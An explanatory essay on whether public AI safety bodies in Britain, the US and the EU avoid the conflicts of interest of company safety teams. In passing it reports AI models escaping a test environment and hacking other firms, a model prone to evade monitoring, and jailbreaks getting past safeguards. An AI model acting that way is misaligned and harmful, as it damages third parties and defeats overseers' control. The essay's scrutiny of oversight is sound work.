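# Are government AI safety bodies free of the conflicts of interest that affect company safety teams, and how could the claim be tested?

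## What are government AI safety bodies, and what does it mean to call them independent?

Government AI safety bodies are publicly funded organisations that test the most capable current AI models, called frontier models, and advise governments on the dangers they find. Britain opened the first in November 2023. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and South Korea followed within about a year. Before that, teams inside the companies that built frontier models did most of the safety testing, and those companies earn money when a model goes on sale.

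Defenders of the public bodies argue that officials who earn nothing from a model's release can report its dangers honestly. Critics reply that the bodies recruit from AI companies, need those companies' permission to see unreleased models, and answer to governments with interests of their own. Who is right depends partly on the body, since they differ a good deal in size and legal power, and partly on what "independence" means.

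### The main bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal existence apart from the ministry. Its staff test models before and after release, measuring, for example, how much a model helps with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold against misuse, and whether it could evade attempts to control it. They also fund outside research and give away some of their testing software. In mid-2026 the institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for the institute over an unspecified period.

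UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. It works through agreements with companies and advice to ministers. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, and Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. The directors had told him that no reliable evidence shows today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute has had other close ties to the prime minister's office. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security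 Institute* (2026).

Its American counterpart, CAISI, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. An Associated Press report of November 2026, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It has no permanent director. Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.

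CAISI both tests AI models and helps the industry that builds them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact within the US government. CAISI staff evaluate American models for risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and they assess foreign models for hidden weaknesses and malign influence. The agreements under which they test company models are voluntary for developers. Unless Congress writes the centre into law, it exists at the discretion of the executive branch. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

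The EU AI Office is the only one of the three that can compel companies to act. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and sits within its digital department, DG CONNECT. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which have many different uses and include those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to frontier models, and companies that do not comply can be fined up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

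Accounts differ on how far these powers apply before a model is on the market. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Uuk (2026), summarising New York Times reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, writes that the Act generally exempts testing done before release. This exemption left it unclear whether the Act covered a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

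The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists a staff of more than 125 in six units, most of which work on things other than testing, such as robotics, health and the spread of AI through the economy. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gave a higher total of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan's July count for the evaluation unit was 36. So roughly 40 people do work comparable to UK AISI's. A comparable budget figure is harder to find. When the Commission was planning the office, it told member states that it had not counted on any additional money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget (Euronews, 2024).

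Some governments place their AI safety bodies further from a ministry. Japan's institute is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a body under the economy ministry, and South Korea's is in a state-funded electronics research institute. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University.

### From delivery to published result

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A simple one might consist of a hundred hacking exercises, each with a hidden password, scored by how many passwords the model finds. Pre-deployment access is permission to run such tests before the developer releases the model.

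In an early case, in autumn 2024, Anthropic gave the British and American institutes temporary access to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff at the two institutes tested it in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software development and the strength of its safeguards. They also tested older models for comparison. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release on 22 October and published a joint report four weeks after the release, on 19 November. The American testers found that publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, usually got past the safeguards they tested.

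Testing an AI model requires judgment at every stage. The company chooses which version to hand over and for how long. The testers choose the exercises and decide how hard to push before concluding that the model cannot do something. Somebody then decides whether to publish a report, when to publish it and how to word it. An interest in the outcome could influence any of these decisions, and several of them leave no trace in the published report. A report can therefore be accurate in every line even if a test that might have produced an awkward result was left out.

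A company has much less control over testing when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and inspect the model without the developer. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST records that CAISI later assessed the model. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it and found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Neither institute needed Z.ai's permission. The leading American companies do not publish the weights of their best models, so testers usually have to ask for access to the systems that matter most.

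### Conflict, bias, capture and independence

Someone has a conflict of interest when they must judge a matter and stand to gain or lose by the verdict, whether or not this distorts their judgment. Because the conflict lies in the judge's position, an outsider can often establish it from a contract or payslip before the judge reaches a verdict.

Bias is a tendency for a judge's verdicts to err more often, or further, on one side than on the other. A single wrong verdict is poor evidence of bias, because honest judges also make mistakes, but over many cases an honest judge's mistakes should fall on both sides.

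An auditor can have a conflict of interest and still do accurate work. Suppose an accountant audits a chain of bakeries that picks her, pays her fee, and can replace her next year. She has a conflict of interest, but the books may be in order, she may check every invoice, and her clean report may be identical to one signed by an auditor with no ties to the chain.

Now suppose another accountant checks a local charity's books for free. He has no money in the charity and no prospect of a job there. But he became friends with its treasurer when they trained together twenty years ago, so he takes the treasurer's word for the cash in the safe and signs accounts that are wrong. The friendship has biased his verdict, even though he has no financial interest in it. Without the friendship, he could still give the public a false report if the charity withheld one month of the year's ledgers. In that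 case he would have neither a conflict of interest nor a bias.

An AI tester on a fixed government salary isn't paid according to what the tests find, but may still be influenced by trust in old colleagues and may see only part of the evidence.

Regulatory capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. It tends to be gradual and hard to pin on any one official. Staff get their information, their colleagues and sometimes their next jobs from the industry, and over the years they come to share its sense of which risks are reasonable. UK AISI and CAISI don't regulate anyone, so the term fits them a little loosely. A captured advisory body would stop asking certain questions and habitually phrase its results the way companies prefer. Pressure from the body's own government is a separate problem, because an official who softens a finding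 to please a minister is serving a political interest, not necessarily the industry's.

Auditors' professional rules require two kinds of independence. Independence in fact means being unaffected by outside interests. Independence in appearance means having arrangements that give outsiders reason to believe this. The relevant arrangements are who appoints the head, who can dismiss her, who sets the budget, and who decides what to publish. Outsiders can't observe an auditor's state of mind, so in practice they rely heavily on appearance. Readers can learn little from the word "independent" alone. ABC News calls CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", though CAISI's acting head also directs the agency above it. All three of the main bodies are outside the companies, but each belongs to the executive branch of the government, or in the EU's case the union of governments,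 that it advises.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that government testers are free of conflicts of interest may mean any of three things. Much of the disagreement arises because one side defends a weaker version of the claim while the other attacks a stronger one.

- (a) Public evaluators have no financial stake in a model's release.
- (b) They are therefore less biased than the safety teams inside companies.
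- (c) They are free of conflicts of interest altogether.

Checking (a) requires specifying whose stake is in question. UK AISI as an institution does not receive a larger budget when a model sells well. Its employees, however, might own shares in a developer or hope to work for one, and the state that employs them might gain from a thriving AI industry through taxes and investment. Most of this is easy to check where a body publishes its budgets, declarations of shareholdings and terms of employment.

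No number of such records could establish (b), because (b) is about verdicts. Testing it requires public and company testers to judge the same model on the same question, and later evidence of whose judgment was more accurate. Counting warnings is not enough, because public testers who raise more alarms may be less biased than the company's team or may be biased toward alarm. A body whose budget grows with public fear has some reason to find dangers. A missed danger does not prove bias either, since a few dozen people examining a model for a few weeks could miss it without being biased. The word "therefore" also requires evidence that the missing financial stake is the cause. Even if public testers turn out to be less biased, the reason might be better staff or a different choice of tests.

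One can accept (b) and reject (a). For example, a civil servant whose pension fund holds a few technology shares may well be less biased than an employee whose bonus depends on the launch. An evaluator could also meet (c) and fail (b), as the charity's accountant did when he was wrong in his friend's favour despite having nothing to gain.

Because (c) is a universal claim, a single counterexample disproves it, and the most that can support it is a thorough search that finds none. Counterexamples are easy to find. NIST says CAISI's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. A centre with those duties has something to lose when it reports that an American model is dangerous. The European Commission likewise expects its AI Office to promote the use of AI as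 well as to police it. In Britain, HM Treasury announced the extra £120 million for UK AISI in a package that also includes a separate government biosecurity laboratory, for which OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. None of this has to have changed a finding to meet the definition of a conflict of interest.

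## What conflicts of interest do company safety teams face, and why would a public body avoid them?

A company safety team tests its employer's models, looks for ways around their safeguards and advises managers on the risks of a launch. Many of its members took the job because those risks worried them. But their employer often pays them partly in shares, sets the launch date, competes with other developers, controls what they publish and can fire them. Each of these creates a conflict of interest. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

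### Pay and shares

Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 showed roughly how much money its staff could lose if the company did badly. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). If the estimate includes the seven co-founders, who each have more than $20 billion, the average for the other employees is at most about $17 million. Early employees presumably hold far more than recent ones, and the estimate does not separate safety staff from the rest.

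Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell most of the rest (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). A safety researcher who had $10 million in shares and sold as many as she could would hold $9 million in shares that she could not sell over the winter. If she then found a fault that delayed the next model, and the share price fell by a fifth, she would lose $1.8 million on paper. American rules bar accountants from auditing a listed company whose shares they own, for much the same reason.

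As a safeguard against shareholder pressure, Anthropic lets a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint four of the company's seven directors, and the board must balance profit against the company's social mission. But the founders can dissolve the trust if they are unanimous and a majority of voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could therefore join forces against the trust in a dispute over, say, whether to hold a model back for two more months of tests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

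Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered such worries on the day of the listing. He said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that having more money made this easier. The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Fore (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic also asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that Amodei has reportedly worried about AI workers putting money before mission. The pledge weakens the founders' motive to enrich themselves, but it does less to reduce their interest in the share price, because a higher price would give them more to donate.

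### Who decides on a launch

Safety staff usually advise on a launch, but executives with revenue targets make the decision. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this and told the technology site TNW that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff inside existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

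This arrangement may help assessors spot problems sooner because they sit beside the engineers, and colleagues can get into the habit of sending warnings to a central team and forgetting them. But the person assessing a danger may now share a manager and a deadline with the people building the product. OpenAI did act on an awkward finding shortly afterwards, in early August, when it slowed its next model after concluding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. It has not said who made that decision.

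OpenAI later released its Astra model despite acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why the company had done so within weeks of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked other firms. The safety finding evidently reached both the executives and the public, but it did not stop the launch.

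Some staff expect this to happen again with more dangerous models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some insiders thought the technical problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely.

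OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and nobody knows how many of the staff agree with them. Still, their worries suggest that owning shares does not simply blind people to danger. If the sources are right, many employees with a great deal of money at stake see the danger clearly but doubt whether the people above them will act on it.

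### Rivals who may release first

Suppose two companies each find a fault in a new model that would take two months to fix. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other. If only one waits, it loses two months of sales and perhaps its lead. Each therefore has a reason to release its model without waiting, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer to wait together. A safety team that recommends a delay is asking its employer to bear the loss alone.

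Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the competition in November 2026 as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing. A stock market listing adds pressure from analysts. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* points out that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, analysts might mark Anthropic down as slow and too safe, even if Anthropic believed it had made the right call.

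Anthropic has changed a written commitment for this reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause development if it could no longer keep its models safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that promise, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The company now publishes its own goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades itself against them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to bind itself unilaterally while competitors pressed ahead.

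Kaplan's argument may well be sound. If a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, the careless ones end up with the most capable models. But the argument would justify continuing at almost any level of danger as long as a rival was close behind, and the company making it profits if people accept it. An outsider can't tell how much of the argument's appeal inside Anthropic comes from its merits.

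The company's later statements are also in tension. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary sounds unconditional, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals unless it develops self-improving AI.

### Control over tests and publication

Managers decide how long a safety team has for its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers from months to days. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work.

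Automation saves time on only some kinds of test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, sorts its tests into tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report, and the institute rates their accuracy as low. Tests that involve more manual work take another week or two. The deepest tests, in which experts probe a model at length or researchers measure how much it helps people with a harmful task, can take several weeks. A team with only a few days can therefore run only the tests least likely to reveal what a model can do. Public testers have this problem too, and the institute calls tight deadlines before a release a key challenge.

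Companies also control what their staff may say about the results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, cited publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

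By 2026 the disputes were about records of incidents rather than research papers. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Representative Casar's office asked OpenAI for the logs and later wrote that the company had failed to release them. OpenAI had instead referred to a blog post, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. Senator Blumenthal's office asked in a letter why OpenAI had not disclosed another incident, the hijacking of a German website. Outside researchers had suggested that the company knew about it by June.

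A company can have good reason to keep logs private, since they may contain working methods of attack. But the company itself weighs that reason against the public's interest in evidence of its own failures.

### Dismissal

The best-documented dispute over dismissals began on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

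OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company has not said publicly what the violations were.

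The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. In it they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Each also gave an individual account:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added.
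- Wang wrote that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a corporation. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

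Both sides agree that the handling of information was at issue, but they disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's findings. The dismissals did not suppress METR's work on the break-in, because METR had already published a detailed report in late August, but they could affect later work. The three people dismissed feared that OpenAI would use their removal to justify ending its arrangement with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

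The dismissals could also discourage candour even if OpenAI was justified. Employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke will tend to avoid anything that resembles what those colleagues did, including talking to an outside evaluator.

An earlier case is just as hard to judge. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed a plan to offer erotica in ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". These two contested cases show that safety staff can lose their jobs amid a dispute over safety, on grounds that the public cannot check, but they do not establish a policy of retaliation.

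### Why company teams may still be candid

Company teams know things that nobody else can, because they work with models still in training and see models the company never releases. Mills reports that unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, so a public tester who waited for a finished product would have had nothing to examine. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, conceded part of the point in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He said that ruling out a dangerous behaviour takes far more resources than detecting one, and that with the access the institute had then, some of the experiments were possible only at the companies.

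Reputation also gives companies a reason to be candid. Anthropic told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that it wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. A company that markets itself as careful has a lot to lose if it hides a danger and outsiders find it. The strategy may not work, though. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

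The effect of legal liability is harder to predict. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November 2026. The prospect of such suits gives a company a reason to find faults before they hurt anyone, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to advise staff against writing down their doubts.

Personal conviction is probably the strongest of these pressures. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. In September 2026 its alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote publicly that development was becoming too fast for the company to keep safe. He was still an employee, and the listing was two months away. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and suggested that it was hard to make sure principles truly guided decisions, according to 10News. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, quit in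 September over safety concerns. Resignations on principle remove candid people from the safety team, and a company that loses enough of them may end up with a more compliant team.

Companies have published findings that harmed them. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company's filing for investors warns that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". The filing is limited evidence of candour, because securities law requires companies to disclose material risks and investors can sue over an omission. OpenAI's admission that Astra would be harder to monitor is better evidence, because it gave critics an obvious objection to the launch.

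OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in falls somewhere between the two. TNW notes that regulators and reporters know what they know because OpenAI told them, and that a company that didn't care how it looked had easier options. But Hugging Face, as the victim, could have disclosed the break-in itself.

These examples show that companies sometimes publish damaging findings, but outsiders cannot work out from them what share is published without knowing how many such findings the companies had.

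### The argument for public evaluators

The British institute wrote in the October 2024 document that third-party evaluations "will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts ...", and that this independence includes the choice of which risks to evaluate. The passage covers private testers as well as governments, and "often" allows for exceptions. The institute is itself a third-party evaluator, so it too had an interest in the claim.

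Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, put more weight on democracy. Governments wanted to understand AI well enough to influence pivotal decisions about it. Leung told TIME that a public-interest body "genuinely representing people" should make those decisions, and that only governments could legitimately do so. TIME wrote that the companies, by contrast, had a market incentive to keep going whatever the tests found.

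Together with the evidence from inside companies, these statements suggest an argument with seven premises:

1. A public evaluator earns no revenue from a model's release. *(Fact about structure.)*
2. It has no model of its own to launch before a rival does. *(Fact about structure.)*
3. The company whose model it tests cannot fire its staff. *(Fact about structure.)*
4. It owes its duty to the public and has no shareholders. *(Fact about structure, as far as the duty on paper goes.)*
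5. An elected government has a legitimate claim to decide which risks the public should bear, and a company does not. *(Value judgment, resting on the fact that voters can remove a government.)*
6. People with no stake in a verdict judge more accurately, and report more fully, than people who have one. *(Prediction about behaviour.)*
7. The evaluator will see enough of the model, and publish enough of what it finds, to be useful. *(Prediction about behaviour.)*

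If all seven hold, the public has good reason to trust the evaluator's report on a model above the developer's own.

The first three premises are easy to check and broadly true of UK AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. They also address the conflicts inside companies most directly. OpenAI cannot fire an official who annoys it or cut her bonus, though her own employer may want its country's companies to beat foreign competitors.

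The fourth premise separates public bodies from companies less sharply than it seems to. Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, also has a written duty to people other than its shareholders, and its critics do not think that settles the question. A civil servant has no profit to balance against their duty, but a written duty is only modest evidence of what anyone will do under pressure.

Leung's argument, the fifth premise, is mainly about who should decide. It does not show that governments measure better, since a legitimate body can still run bad tests. It applies most strongly to the choice of what to test, which is both a decision and part of measurement. The British institute, for example, has studied whether models can manipulate people's beliefs and what psychological risks they carry. A company that sells an engaging chatbot has less reason to study either question closely.

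Much of the disagreement is about the sixth premise. It is plausible, and it is why other professions have rules about conflicts of interest, but it treats honest reporting and accurate results as the same thing. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking exercises when skilled people push it hard. The company's team, with full access and plenty of time, gets it to complete 58. With a launch approaching, they persuade themselves not to count three doubtful cases and report 55. A public team has ten days, gets the model to complete 40, and reports 40. The public team has been more honest, but the company's figure is much closer to the truth. With equal time and access the public team would probably have done better, so the sixth premise depends heavily on the seventh.

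The institute's leaders, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that their tests were not safety certificates and that they could not release all their results, which often contain sensitive material. They described the government's plan to give the institute a basis in law as a critical step towards "the power and independence required" for its work. Two years later, the institute still has no legal power to require a company to provide a model.

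## Do staff and money tie public evaluators to the companies they test?

A company cannot fire the government officials who test its models, but it may have employed them before and may hope to hire them later. It can also help fund research they manage and sign agreements with the ministry they work for. The public record of these ties is most complete for Britain, so most of the evidence concerns UK AISI.

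### Recruits from the companies

UK AISI hired several of its most senior technical people from developers whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, co-led a team at Google Brain, then led a safety team at OpenAI and another at Google DeepMind, according to the UK government's account of his appointment in early 2024. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor and entrepreneur, according to the institute's list of leaders.

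People with a government background run the institute and deal with ministers, while former company researchers have had a large say in how it tests models. The first director, Oliver Ilott, left for a more senior post in the same ministry. His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, who took over in August 2026, had long advised the government on AI, technology and investment, and had founded a start-up that helped households with their bills (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

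It is unclear how far down the institute's ranks this pattern extends. The institute advertises that its technical staff of more than 100 include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it gives no proportion, and the description would fit a staff with ten former company employees or one with sixty.

The American institute hired less from the companies at first. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists its 2024 leadership team. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, had run an OpenAI team that worked on making language models behave as intended. Most of the others came from universities or government. Hiring from industry has also carried a political risk, since the government later removed Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher, from the centre.

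Lucilla Sioli, the first director of the EU AI Office, was a long-serving Commission official. There appears to be no public list showing how many of the roughly 40 people in the office's safety unit once worked for a developer.

### Moves to the companies

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, is the clearest case of someone moving from a testing body to a developer. She was an economic policy adviser to President Biden before her appointment in February 2024, TIME reported. During her year in charge, the institute reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to a biography published by Concordia, a conference organiser, though that title suggests neither model testing nor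 lobbying.

The published record offers little support for the suspicion that Kelly went easy on Anthropic with a job there in mind. While she was director, her institute helped publish the November 2024 report that jailbreaks usually got past Claude's safeguards. One unfavourable report doesn't rule out gentler treatment elsewhere, but the change of president also gave her an obvious reason to look for other work.

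No conditions specific to her move appear to be public. Under general American law, former officials may never represent a new employer before the government on a particular contract or agreement that they personally worked on. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops a former official from privately advising her new employer.

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister whose government founded UK AISI, became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in October 2025. The conditions appear in the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025), from the body that then vetted the jobs of former ministers. Sunak may not use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he could not:

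- lobby the British government for Anthropic, or start any contact with it on the company's behalf;
- advise the company on bids or contracts involving the government;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

He told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments that he would give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had set up with his wife. The committee also considered a paid post for him at Microsoft in the same month.

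The two-year limits ran from July 2024, when Sunak left Downing Street, to July 2026, so they covered only about nine months of his work for Anthropic. The ban on using privileged information has no end date, and parliamentary rules separately forbid him to lobby for pay while he is an MP.

The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see Sunak's job at Anthropic as a reward for decisions he made in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his that was specific to Anthropic, and he had met the company only at a roundtable in May 2023 and perhaps at some large events. The roundtable seems to have been the Downing Street meeting at which, according to TIME, Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their models before release. He asked the same of all three companies, which supports the committee's conclusion, but the meeting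 also helped to set the terms on which the government tests his future employer's models.

A third case involves a different public body, ARIA, which funds high-risk research, but it shows how British officials handle a conflict of interest while it is happening. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, had advised the prime minister on AI and written the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's 2025 plan for using AI to grow the economy. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to run its dealings with governments outside North America, and that he intended to keep the ARIA post.

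Officials had known since 31 July about the plan for Clifford to join Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August they agreed that he could also keep his job at ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not pass on what he learned at ARIA. His appointment at Anthropic became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote that holding both roles created "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA. The Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while he said that he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

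Clifford stayed until 6 November under tighter terms. While he remained, ARIA could not sign partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. Critics such as Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected to the move itself, arguing that British start-ups would now face a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to have championed them.

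The officials followed their code of conduct and judged that recusal, meaning withdrawal from particular decisions, was enough. That judgment stood for less than a week after it became public. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. McDonald gave no example in his reply, but he asked officials to look at strengthening the department's procedures. A committee chair would be unlikely to write a letter about a mid-level tester with a similar conflict, so the officials' first judgment would probably stand.

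Reporters noticed where Kelly, Sunak and Clifford went because all three were prominent. Nobody appears to have published a count of the ordinary testers who have left UK AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office to join an AI developer, so it is impossible to tell whether such moves are rare or common.

### How these ties could affect a test

Government testers have a financial reason to move to the companies they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has drawn leading technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers and engineers roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Even on the lower reading of NPR's figures, Anthropic employees other than the founders held shares worth up to $17 million each on average in November 2026, which is close to ninety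 years of the institute's top advertised salary. The gap in pay is clearly large, although recent recruits to Anthropic would hold far less than the average.

The pay gap could influence a tester in either direction. Someone who cared mainly about money would probably not have taken the government job, but a few years at a public institute could be good preparation for a much better-paid job.

How the hope of a job at a developer affects a tester's work depends on what developers want from recruits. They need people who can break their models, so finding a serious flaw might improve her prospects. Describing the flaw in terms that embarrass the company, or telling ministers that a launch should wait, would help her less. The hope of a job could therefore leave her measurements accurate but make her reports milder. Studies of the revolving door in other fields have looked for both leniency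 and strictness meant to show off skill.

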